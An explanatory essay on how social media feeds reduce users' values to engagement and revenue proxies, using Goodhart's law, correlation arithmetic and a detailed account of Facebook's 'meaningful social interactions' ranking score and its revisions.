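# How Social Media Feeds Turn Human Values into Metrics, and How the Metrics Distort on the Way to Companies and Markets

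## The chain from what people value to quarterly revenue

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X each show their users a feed, a stream of posts or videos that a recommender system picks for each person. A recommender system is a program that chooses a few items from a pool too large for anyone to look through. The companies behind the feeds earn most of their revenue from advertising. Their users want many things, from news of an old friend to a bread recipe, and some of what they want is hard to measure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) borrows a definition of values from the design literature: "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Data from a phone can't measure this directly, so engineers, managers and investors use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about.

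*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) draws these proxies as a chain. A user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics in the recommender system, then daily active users in the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. The drawing illustrates a broader argument for richer ways of representing what people value. The paper notes that institutions do not form a strict hierarchy in practice, so the loss need not grow at every step. Elsewhere, it gives a slightly different chain, in which daily active users become ad impressions (the number of times ads appear on people's screens) and then revenue.

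*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines the two middle links of the chain, engagement and retention. Engagement is a user's action on one item, such as a click, a like, a comment, or seconds spent watching. Retention is whether a user keeps choosing to come back. Platforms track it with daily active users (DAU), the number of people who use the service on a given day, or monthly active users (MAU), the same count over a month. The definitions come from a daylong workshop with 18 participants. Because most of the platforms' evidence is private, several of the paper's findings rest on what people from seven large platforms reported there.

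There is an argument for each substitution in the chain. Engagement stands in for what people want because behaviour is plentiful and easy to record. *Agentic AI*, a 2026 overview of recommender design, cites earlier research that behavioural signals arrive in higher volume than ratings, avoid the ambiguity of rating scales, and reflect what users do rather than what they say. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which people give when asked. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that engineers often defend engagement on these grounds and regard any separate judgement of quality as paternalistic. Edelman and colleagues object that revealed preferences bundle together everything that affects behaviour, including impulse, social pressure and addiction, so an hour of scrolling leaves much the same record whether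 the person was interested or came to regret it.

Engagement then stands in for retention. In Cunningham's account, company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase retention. Engagement seems to be a reasonably good means to that end, since in experiments users with engagement-ranked feeds come back more often than users with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first.

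Finally, the number of active users serves as a proxy for revenue. Cunningham observed in 2023 that most listed platforms reported only one non-financial number in their quarterly earnings, a count of active users. Cunningham knew of no company that published total engagement. But the number of active users is only loosely linked to revenue. Stray and colleagues point out that even on ad-funded services, one recommender often chooses the posts while another, with a different objective, chooses the ads.

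### How a feed puts posts in order

*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) gives an inside account of how Facebook ranks posts. When a user opens the app, the system gathers every post that the user's friends, groups and pages have shared since the last visit. It adds older posts that the user never reached, and posts the user has already seen if friends have since started an interesting conversation under them. Each user typically has more than a thousand candidate posts. Integrity checks screen them all for problem content, and a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500. Larger neural networks then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system combines these predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A last pass adds variety, so that the user does not get one video after another.

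X describes a similar design for its "For You" feed. Candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole platform, and one model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement. In both systems the core of the ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = w1·p(like) + w2·p(comment) + w3·p(share) + ...

Here p(like) is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will like this post, and w1 is the number of points the platform gives a like. An action that a person almost never takes adds almost nothing to the score, because its probability is close to zero. According to Cunningham and colleagues, real ranking scores also include hundreds of other terms and adjustments, some of them for content quality.

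A company's judgement enters through the weights it gives to each action. In Twitter's 2023 code, a like counted for 0.5 points and a reply for 13.5, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*. Twitter, now called X, released code for its current feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. Social Media Today, relying on a Business Insider reporter's reading of X's source code, puts a reply at around 5 points and a share by copied link at around 20. By its account, such a share is worth forty times a like, so a like still counts for about 0.5, while a reply counts for less than half of what it did in 2023.

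Now take two invented posts and ignore every other term. One is a friend's holiday photo, the other a provocative question about politics.

| Post | p(like) | p(reply) | Score with reply = 13.5 | Score with reply = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.150 + 0.135 = 0.285 | 0.150 + 0.050 = 0.200 |
| Political question | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.050 + 0.270 = 0.320 | 0.050 + 0.100 = 0.150 |

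The political question ranks first under the older weight, and the photo ranks first under the newer one. The order flips where a reply is worth exactly 10 points, even if the posts and the reader stay the same. The order depends only on the ratio of the weights, and a reply went from being worth 27 likes to being worth 10.

Platforms would like to weight replies and other actions in the way that maximizes long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find those weights. Experiments give trustworthy results, but they have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Past usage data is plentiful and gives more precise estimates, but hidden differences between users bias those estimates. The workshop participants offered the rule of thumb that actions requiring effort or intent (a long comment, a bookmark, a repost with text) tend to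 predict retention better than passive ones.

Lada and colleagues call the aim of Facebook's ranking "long-term value" and say that surveys determine how much each predicted action should count. The surveys ask, for instance, whether a post was worth the user's time. This is a real attempt to tie the score to something users would endorse. But surveys reach only a small fraction of users and posts, so platforms train models to predict the answers everyone else would have given. One platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically correlate with actual answers at around 0.2, which is weak. Facebook's best-known set of weights was called "meaningful social interactions", which *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes as an explicit proxy for well-being.

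### Four things a platform can maximize

Critics often say that platforms maximize engagement, and companies often deny it. Both can be right, because a company sets objectives at several levels (Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four).

| Level | What it decides | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | The order of posts in one person's feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
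| Launch test, one to two weeks | Whether a new feature or ranking change goes live | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Team goal, six to twelve months | Whether a team's combined changes worked, compared with a holdout group that never received them | Change in impressions, DAU or quality |
| Topline metric | How well a team or the whole company is doing | DAU, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |

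"Facebook maximizes engagement" is roughly true of the ranking score, but false of the topline metric if Cunningham is right about what leaders want. The levels interact, though. If a team with a yearly goal for DAU believes that clicks lead to DAU, it will launch changes that raise clicks. Over many launches, the ranking score drifts toward whatever performs best in two-week tests.

Companies do not simply test every change against the number they care about, mainly for statistical reasons. Product teams call that number the "north star". It is typically long-term growth or revenue, and *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) reports that many experiments fail to move it significantly. Part of the trouble is that a real effect of ordinary size is lost in the noise. The problem looks severe for at least one company. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) compared 69 candidate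 proxies over an archive of 262 experiments, with a north star of profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. Of all 70 metrics, the north star was the one the experiments measured least reliably. The researchers say they cannot show the same for other platforms.

So teams turn to metrics that respond faster. Using past experiments, *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) finds that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the worse it tracks movements in the long-term north star metric. Clicks respond within days but are a poor guide to results a year later, while a measure that tracks those results well may barely move in two weeks. Engineers can reduce this trade-off with better proxies. At Pinterest, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) approximates a recommendation's long-term value by what a user does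 after seeing it. Later saves and long clicks count in its favour, at a discounted weight, and signs of low-quality interactions count against it. This method still uses near-term behaviour as a proxy, but the proxies in the middle of the chain are partly a response to noise, and even a company with the best intentions would need some of them.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

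That sentence covers several failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its relation to the goal. Examples of all four are easy to find in a feed.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, and picking high values of the proxy also picks high values of the noise. The post at the top of a feed is there partly because the model overestimated it.
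- Extremal: the relation held in the ordinary range and fails far outside it. Twenty minutes a day in an app may well mean that someone enjoys it, while seven hours a day may mean that something is wrong.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Close friends comment on each other's posts, but a notification that nags people to comment produces comments without closeness.
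- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, learn what the measure is and work toward it. Publishers write headlines that win clicks for articles that disappoint.

These errors often occur together, but they need different fixes. Regressional error is the mildest, and it is unavoidable because every inexact measure has it. A more accurate prediction model reduces it but does nothing about nagging notifications. Where publishers are gaming the score, such a model may make matters worse, because it will accurately predict that people click on their headlines.

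### What each link costs

In the regressional case, we can calculate the loss exactly if the quantities follow normal distributions (bell curves). We measure each quantity in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread. Animal breeders solved this problem long ago, because they choose parents by a measurable trait to improve genetic merit, which they can't measure directly. Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix* reproduces a table from a genetics textbook showing that the top 10% of a population on some measure average 1.755 SD above the population mean, and the top 1% average 2.665 SD above it.

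The goal rises by less than the proxy. When two normal quantities correlate at r, an item that is one SD above average on the proxy is, on average, r SD above average on the goal. Selecting the top 10% by the proxy therefore raises the goal by 1.755 × r SD. This is the breeder's equation, which *Selection intensity* gives as the product of intensity, accuracy and spread. By this formula, selecting the top 10% by a predicted survey answer that correlates at 0.2 with the real answer would raise the real answer by 0.35 SD.

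Suppose the correlations between value and engagement, engagement and DAU, and DAU and revenue are each 0.7, which is generous by the standards of social science. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that whatever makes engagement a bad guide to value is unrelated to whatever makes DAU a bad guide to engagement. Then the correlation between value and revenue is the product of the three.

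| Selecting by | Correlation with value | Gain in value, top 10% | Gain in value, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value itself | 1 | 1.755 SD | 2.67 SD |
| Engagement | 0.7 | 1.23 SD | 1.87 SD |
| DAU | 0.49 | 0.86 SD | 1.31 SD |
| Revenue | 0.343 | 0.60 SD | 0.91 SD |

Three good links keep about a third of the benefit. The remaining gain of 0.60 SD is medium-sized, so on these assumptions a firm that pursued only revenue would still do its users some good without intending to. The table makes the real chain look better than it is by assuming a single pool of candidates scored on all four quantities. In practice, a platform sorts posts by predicted engagement, product changes by their effect on DAU, and business plans by revenue. The correlation between engagement and value could be quite different across posts than across product changes.

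Selecting harder never hurts in this model because it assumes a bell curve. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% widens the gap between proxy and goal, but the goal keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization becomes useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the discrepancy has a long tail. A feed in which a few posts draw enormous engagement for reasons unrelated to their worth looks like a long-tailed case, and ranking picks out those posts.

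The independence assumption matters even more. Without it, if X correlates with Y at a and Y with Z at b, the correlation between X and Z can lie anywhere between ab − √((1−a²)(1−b²)) and ab + √((1−a²)(1−b²)). The essay *When is correlation transitive* proves that both ends are attainable. For two links of 0.7, the range is −0.02 to 1. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* shows that the two links determine the sign of the end-to-end correlation only if their squares add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.98. With a third link of 0.7, the lower limit falls to −0.73. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) treats each correlation as the cosine of an angle, which explains the drop. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and three such turns in the same direction add up to about 137 degrees, whose cosine is −0.73.

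Two measures can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. A reader's comment under *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive* by Giles (2015) gives a simple example. If A and B are independent and equally variable, and C is their sum, then C correlates with each at about 0.71, but A and B are uncorrelated. In a feed, suppose A is how much a post brings people closer, B is how strongly it pulls them back out of habit, and engagement is the sum of the two. If DAU responds only to habit, engagement is a good proxy for closeness and DAU is a good proxy for engagement. Teams that each checked one of these links would find no problem, even though DAU is worthless as a proxy for closeness.

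That is close to the worst case, and there is no special reason to expect it. If the two correlations are all we know, the best guess for the end-to-end correlation is their product, which is 0.49 for two links of 0.7. But people usually know something about what drives the numbers, and the habit story is plausible enough that it would be careless to rely on the product.

Something like this failure of transitivity occurs on real platforms. Cunningham concludes that, across posts, engagement and quality each correlate positively with retention but negatively with each other. Quality here means fairly objective things, such as a headline that does not mislead. Nobody can observe a single post's effect on retention, so the evidence comes from experiments. Ranking by engagement raises retention over an unranked feed, and adding some weight on quality often raises it further.

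The same model gives the best weights for combining the two signals. Let e be the correlation between engagement and retention, q the correlation between quality and retention, and g the correlation between engagement and quality. After scaling, engagement should get a weight of (e − gq)/(1 − g²) and quality a weight of (q − ge)/(1 − g²). With the invented values e = 0.4, q = 0.2 and g = −0.3, the weights are 0.51 and 0.35, and the combined score correlates with retention at 0.52, compared with 0.4 for engagement alone. Picking the top 10% by the combined score then gains 0.92 SD of retention instead of 0.70. A second proxy helps most when it is negatively correlated with the one already in use, which helps explain why platforms that rank mainly by engagement still put weight on quality.

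At the upper end of the range, two links of 0.7 are compatible with an end-to-end correlation of 1, which means that a later measure can track value better than the one before it. This is a numerical version of the caveat in Edelman and colleagues' caption. The same possibility underlies the platforms' best defence, which is that people may click on rubbish but will drift away if it disappoints them. On this argument, a company that watches retention over years will catch what a click count misses. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study at Netflix, makes a similar assumption when it says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. Whether that holds for a free social app depends on how much people return out of satisfaction and how much out of habit, which arithmetic cannot settle.

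### People adapt to the metric

People who make posts learn what the ranking rewards and change what they post, whereas the discussion so far has treated the pool of posts as fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it. They also retell the story, possibly a legend, that a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras.

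Cunningham has a small model of what this does to headlines. A reader sees a headline with appeal s and decides whether to click. The click is worth s to the reader if the publisher is honest and nothing if not. Dishonest publishers can give a headline any appeal they like, so they concentrate on highly appealing headlines until readers, who roughly understand this, discount those headlines. In equilibrium, headlines with appeal below a threshold k are all true. Above it, dishonest publishers post (s − k)/k headlines for every honest one. At twice the threshold, this is one false headline per true one, and at four times the threshold, it is three.

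Above the threshold, the average value of a click is always exactly k, since half of 2k and a quarter of 4k both equal k. Extra appeal beyond that point therefore does not help predict what a reader will get, though a correlation measured before the publishers adapted would have suggested that it does.

Users and ranking systems also change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment on a content moderation campaign with a social purpose. The campaign temporarily changed what people did, and the recommender learned from that behaviour as if it reflected ordinary preferences. The platform ended up more engaging after the campaign was over, though nobody had been gaming the system. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) presents a benchmark that models how people respond to a platform's rules. In it,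 a policy that optimizes engagement alone performs poorly, because engagement can rise with conflict and manipulation as easily as with relevance. The benchmark's results depend on how its builders model people's responses, so they are weaker evidence than the field experiment.

A single correlation also hides differences between people. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for grading proxies in online experiments, searches for segments of users in which a proxy gives the wrong signal even though it works well on average. For example, a measure could be accurate for most users but badly misleading for teenagers or people who use the app all night.

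Companies also adapt, by replacing proxies that no longer work. Early recommenders often relied on clicks, and clickbait was one of the first problems people noticed. Many platforms then added measures that are harder to game, such as the time a reader spends on a page. Stray and colleagues (2021) warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

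## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score

In January 2018 Facebook changed the main proxy it used to rank posts in its main feed, then called News Feed. The new score, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points for the ways people respond to each other's posts, and a thoughtful comment earned far more than a like. Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. The documents are fragmentary and come from a critic of the company, but many are working notes in which employees explain the score, measure its effects and argue about it.

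### Falling comments and a public promise

Comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz, describes a fear inside the company that users might eventually leave altogether. Data scientists studied the decline but "never really figured out why metrics declined", as one of them wrote in 2020. They suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

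In public, Facebook talked about well-being. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) quotes Zuckerberg's announcement that product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". The feed would rank posts from friends and family higher and posts from publishers and brands lower. Zuckerberg expected time spent and some measures of engagement to go down at first.

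Inside the company, the goal was to reverse the decline in comments and get people posting again. In a training video that Hagey and Horwitz describe, an employee cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". Anyone who believed that could pursue both purposes without hypocrisy. Which purpose came first would matter only if they conflicted, as they did in 2020.

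In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) told investors that it had cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. In Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg put the reduction at about 5%. With 1.4 billion daily active users, that comes to about two minutes a day per user, out of roughly 43. Facebook made these changes before the January announcement, so the figure does not measure the effect of MSI.

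The same quality changes contributed to a loss of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada from one quarter to the next. Revenue still rose 47% over the year before, to $12.97 billion. The number of ads shown grew only 4%, while the average price of an ad rose 43%. Zuckerberg argued that people will put up with ads to see something they care about but are more likely to skip an ad beside a viral video. For that reason, he said, time spent had never been the main driver of the business. The quarter shows that a company can give up some time spent and some daily users in its richest market while its revenue grows quickly, but it doesn't prove Zuckerberg's argument, because ad prices depend on many other things.

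### How the points worked

Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an October 2021 CNN report by Metz, describes the process using an internal note from December 2017. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Facebook also predicted how many more original posts people would write, using experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments.

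The experiments measured whether receiving a comment prompted people to post again. That helps a company that is short of posts, but it doesn't show that either person found the exchange meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noticed that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments. Reshares also earned points, even though the surveys found that many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

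At launch, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare could also count as significant if it included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

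Published point values differ, mostly because Facebook kept changing them. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report based on the same disclosures, traces the weight of a reaction from 2017 onward. The following sequence combines its dates with Metz's account of the launch.

| Date | Weights, with a like worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 2017, before MSI | Every emoji reaction 5 |
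| First half of 2018 | Reaction 5, reshare without text 5, event reply 15, significant comment, message or reshare 30 |
| 2018, probably the second half | Every reaction 4 |
| 2020 | Every reaction 1.5 |
| September or October 2020 | Angry 0, love and sad 2, single-character comments 0 (previously 15) |

The remaining disagreement is over replies to event invitations. Metz gives 15 points for a reply, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply and 30 for a significant one. Metz's figure comes from the December 2017 note, and theirs are undated. The last row covers two months because an internal post of 15 September forecast the changes for around 1 October.

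To see what the launch weights rewarded, suppose 100 people see a family photo and 100 people see a political post written to make people angry.

| Interaction | Points each | Family photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 30 → 30 points | 5 → 5 points |
| Love or angry reactions | 5 | 10 → 50 points | 15 → 75 points |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 4 → 20 points |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 → 60 points | 10 → 300 points |
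| Reshares with text | 30 | 0 | 2 → 60 points |
| Total before closeness | | 140 points | 460 points |

Suppose that relatives respond to the photo at full weight, while everyone arguing under the political post is a stranger. The multiplier of 0.3 cuts the political post to 138 points, about level with the photo. If the argument is inside a group, the political post gets 230 points. If friends are arguing with friends, it keeps all 460. The closeness multiplier therefore substantially discounted quarrels among strangers, but a quarrel among relatives still scored very high.

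The table counts interactions after they happen. Facebook used these counts to judge whether its changes were working, but it used predicted probabilities of interactions to order a feed.

Friendship was also an imperfect proxy for closeness. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had changed what it means to add a friend. The employee's reasoning was that adding a friend has almost no downside when the feed hides posts from people you have little in common with, so people accept friends they barely care about and then share fewer personal things with them. Other employees disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, ranking gradually weakened one of the signals that MSI relied on.

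Facebook had the outline of a better test of closeness. Merrill and Oremus report experiments in which Facebook showed some people more often to randomly chosen friends, then checked whether the pairs kept communicating after the extra exposure ended. A lasting rise in contact would be much better evidence of a stronger tie than many comments under one post. But it would take far longer to measure, and the team had a month to choose the weights.

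### Downstream scoring

Facebook counted what other people might do with a post as well as what the user might do. A component called "downstream MSI" raised a post in the user's feed if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

Suppose Ana's aunt shares an article about immigration. It irritates Ana, and she is unlikely to comment, but she might share it. If she does, her old classmates will probably argue about it, and a few of them will pass it on to people Ana has never met. Downstream scoring counts those expected arguments toward the article's score when Facebook ranks posts for Ana. A photo of the aunt's garden might please Ana more, but downstream scoring adds little to its score because hardly anyone would pass it on.

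A simple model shows how strongly counting the whole expected chain of shares can favour provocative posts. Suppose each share leads, on average, to r further shares, where r is less than 1. One initial share then produces an average of 1/(1 − r) shares, including itself. At r = 0.2 the total is 1.25 shares, at 0.8 it is 5, and at 0.9 it is 10. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 takes only a small change in people's willingness to share, but it doubles the total. A publisher who can raise r a little by making readers angry therefore gets a large reward. Facebook's models were certainly more complicated, but a score that counts the whole chain will magnify small differences in much the same way.

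The result is the kind of long tail that El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved can make hard optimization of a proxy harmful. Merrill and Oremus report that the average Facebook post had a ranking score of a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few posts could reach a billion. One of Facebook's remedies for a bad post was to halve its score, but a post cut from a billion points to half a billion still ranked at the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." The reporters do not attribute the largest scores to downstream MSI in particular. Other weights could also be extreme, and a live video could get up to 600 times the usual weight.

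### How publishers and parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. Hagey and Horwitz report that a BuzzFeed list about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

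Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Facebook had told publishers to expect to lose traffic to posts from friends and family. But his complaint was about which articles still did well, and Facebook's own data supported it. In a November 2018 memo described by Metz, a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher predicted that some publishers would do the right thing while others would take the more profitable path, at the expense of their audience's well-being.

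European political parties told Facebook much the same. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly but, in the end, "you use what works". Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. Facebook's researchers included these accounts in an internal report in April 2019, and heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

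Politicians who run negative campaigns would rather blame an algorithm, and a party's estimate of its own negativity is weak evidence. Hagey and Horwitz also cite the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017. The clashes could easily account for that rise. The parties' story is still believable because parties in several countries described the same incentive, and the points did create it. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, except that many of the people working toward the score said they disliked what they were doing.

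### What the score achieved

MSI did much of what Facebook's managers wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 found it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz quotes a more positive assessment from a November 2019 note, which said MSI had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. Both accounts of time spent may be right, since people can spend longer looking at the feed but less time on Facebook overall.

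The link from engagement to daily users was weaker in some countries than in others, and it did not last. By April 2018 the company had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, who responded better to more recommended video. By the end of September it had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer helped increase sessions, or separate visits to the app.

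Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which supports the original idea. But when data scientists surveyed people repeatedly in the summer of 2018, within months of the launch, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined, even though the score was rising and the daily user count was mostly improving.

Researchers inside the company traced much of the trouble to reshares, writing that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." This is a correlation, and reshared posts might have been worse than others under any ranking. Stronger evidence came when Facebook changed individual parts of the score and measured the effects.

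### Repairs, accepted and refused

Some employees worried about the angry reaction from the start. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces a staff member's question about whether a weight of five would fill the feed with controversial posts instead of agreeable ones. Users had reason to be confused about the button, since Zuckerberg once encouraged people to click "angry" on things they disliked. Merrill and Oremus point out that doing so led Facebook to show them more of the same.

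In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and false health claims. That year employees proposed cutting several reactions to the value of a like or to nothing. At the last minute, managers dropped a plan to extend the change worldwide. "The voice of caution won out", a staff member wrote, by "not trying to distinguish different reaction types and hence different emotions". Employees made a serious argument for caution, that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts provoking it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. But giving every reaction the same weight was also a choice about emotions, and a crude one in places such as Myanmar, where people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

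The argument that finally prevailed came from research showing that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points in 2020, then set "angry" to zero that autumn. Public relations also played a part. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal in which the team asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

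When the weight of the "angry" reaction went to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these reductions were, so it is hard to tell how much the feed improved. Users' level of activity did not change, which is not very surprising given how rarely people clicked "angry": 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At 1.5 points per reaction, anger supplied less than 1% of the points from those three buttons, so removing it could hardly change the total.

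In the invented example above, removing the angry reaction takes away only 75 of the political post's 460 points, while comments supply 300. Any larger fix had to address comments and reshares, which were also the interactions Facebook most wanted to increase.

Facebook made one such repair in the spring of 2020, when it removed downstream MSI from the ranking of civic and health posts. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. In April Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend the change to other kinds of content. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote to colleagues afterwards. She said he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

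At this point the two purposes of 2018 diverged. Employees proposed removing part of MSI because they thought it rewarded the wrong interactions, and removing it would necessarily lower MSI. That drop was a good objection only if the lost points stood for something valuable, which was what the employees disputed. Zuckerberg had a reason to care about the number, since MSI had once helped bring people back each day. But by 2020 his ranking team had already concluded that it no longer did this well.

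Limiting the repair to civic and health posts also meant that Facebook had to recognize them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal plan, notes that the software for identifying civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. The plan proposed removing downstream scoring for all content there and comparing this with two other limits on reshares. One would slow posts that were spreading quickly from person to person, and the other would demote posts two or more reshares from the original. Each change would go to 1% of users in most of the highest-risk countries for a month, with another 1% as a control group. None of the changes required judging what a post said, which the team considered easier to defend. The team would evaluate them by their effects on misinformation, inflammatory content, MSI and sessions.

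Facebook went further with political content in August 2021. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that tests would put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. They said some engagement signals are better indicators of what people value than others. In surveys, people in the tests said they saw less of what they did not find valuable, and Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

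This repair had a different aim, since Facebook mainly wanted to show people less politics. Politics fell from 6% of views around the 2020 election to under 3%, according to Social Media Today's summary of a January 2023 Wall Street Journal report. But people who want less arguing may still want news, and Facebook's wider campaign to demote politics reduced views of publishers it rated as high quality more than views of outlets that users trusted less. The campaign also increased complaints about misinformation.

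### Facebook's defence

Asked about the 2018 change, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the internal memos made a narrower claim, that the score rewarded publishers and parties for being more divisive than they would otherwise have been. Long-standing divisions are consistent with that claim and may even have made the reward larger.

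Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. The spokesperson said the company had done significant research, tested the score at various strengths in three trials before launch, and kept refining it afterwards. The record supports most of this. Facebook revised the weights several times, and Cameron and colleagues list internal notes on excluding bullying, engagement bait and excessive comments from the metric.

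Even a careful trial on a small share of users before launch could not show how publishers would respond to the score, because no publisher rewrites its headlines for a small fraction of its readers. It could show only how the users in the trial responded to a different feed. Running the trial for longer would not have helped much. Facebook removed quality adjustments for some users in a two-year test, and publishers still faced nearly the same audience as before. The company could find out how BuzzFeed or a Polish party would adapt only by launching the score and watching.

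Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, gave the most reasonable version of the defence. He said that any optimization gets exploited in some ways, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find those ways and reduce the damage. On this view, we should judge the company by how it responded to its researchers' findings, and that record is mixed. Merrill and Oremus report that in April 2019 the company introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but it kept giving points for those reactions until the autumn of 2020. It removed downstream scoring from health posts early in the pandemic, but not from most other posts.

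### How Facebook ranks its feed now

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook ranks posts from the friends, groups and pages a user follows. The steps are much the same as in 2021. The listed predictions include whether the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or have a strong intent to interact with a connection. A separate system picks posts from accounts the user does not follow. For that system, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions of how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it or share it privately. Closeness between the user and the author can have little effect on these recommendations, because the two usually have no tie.

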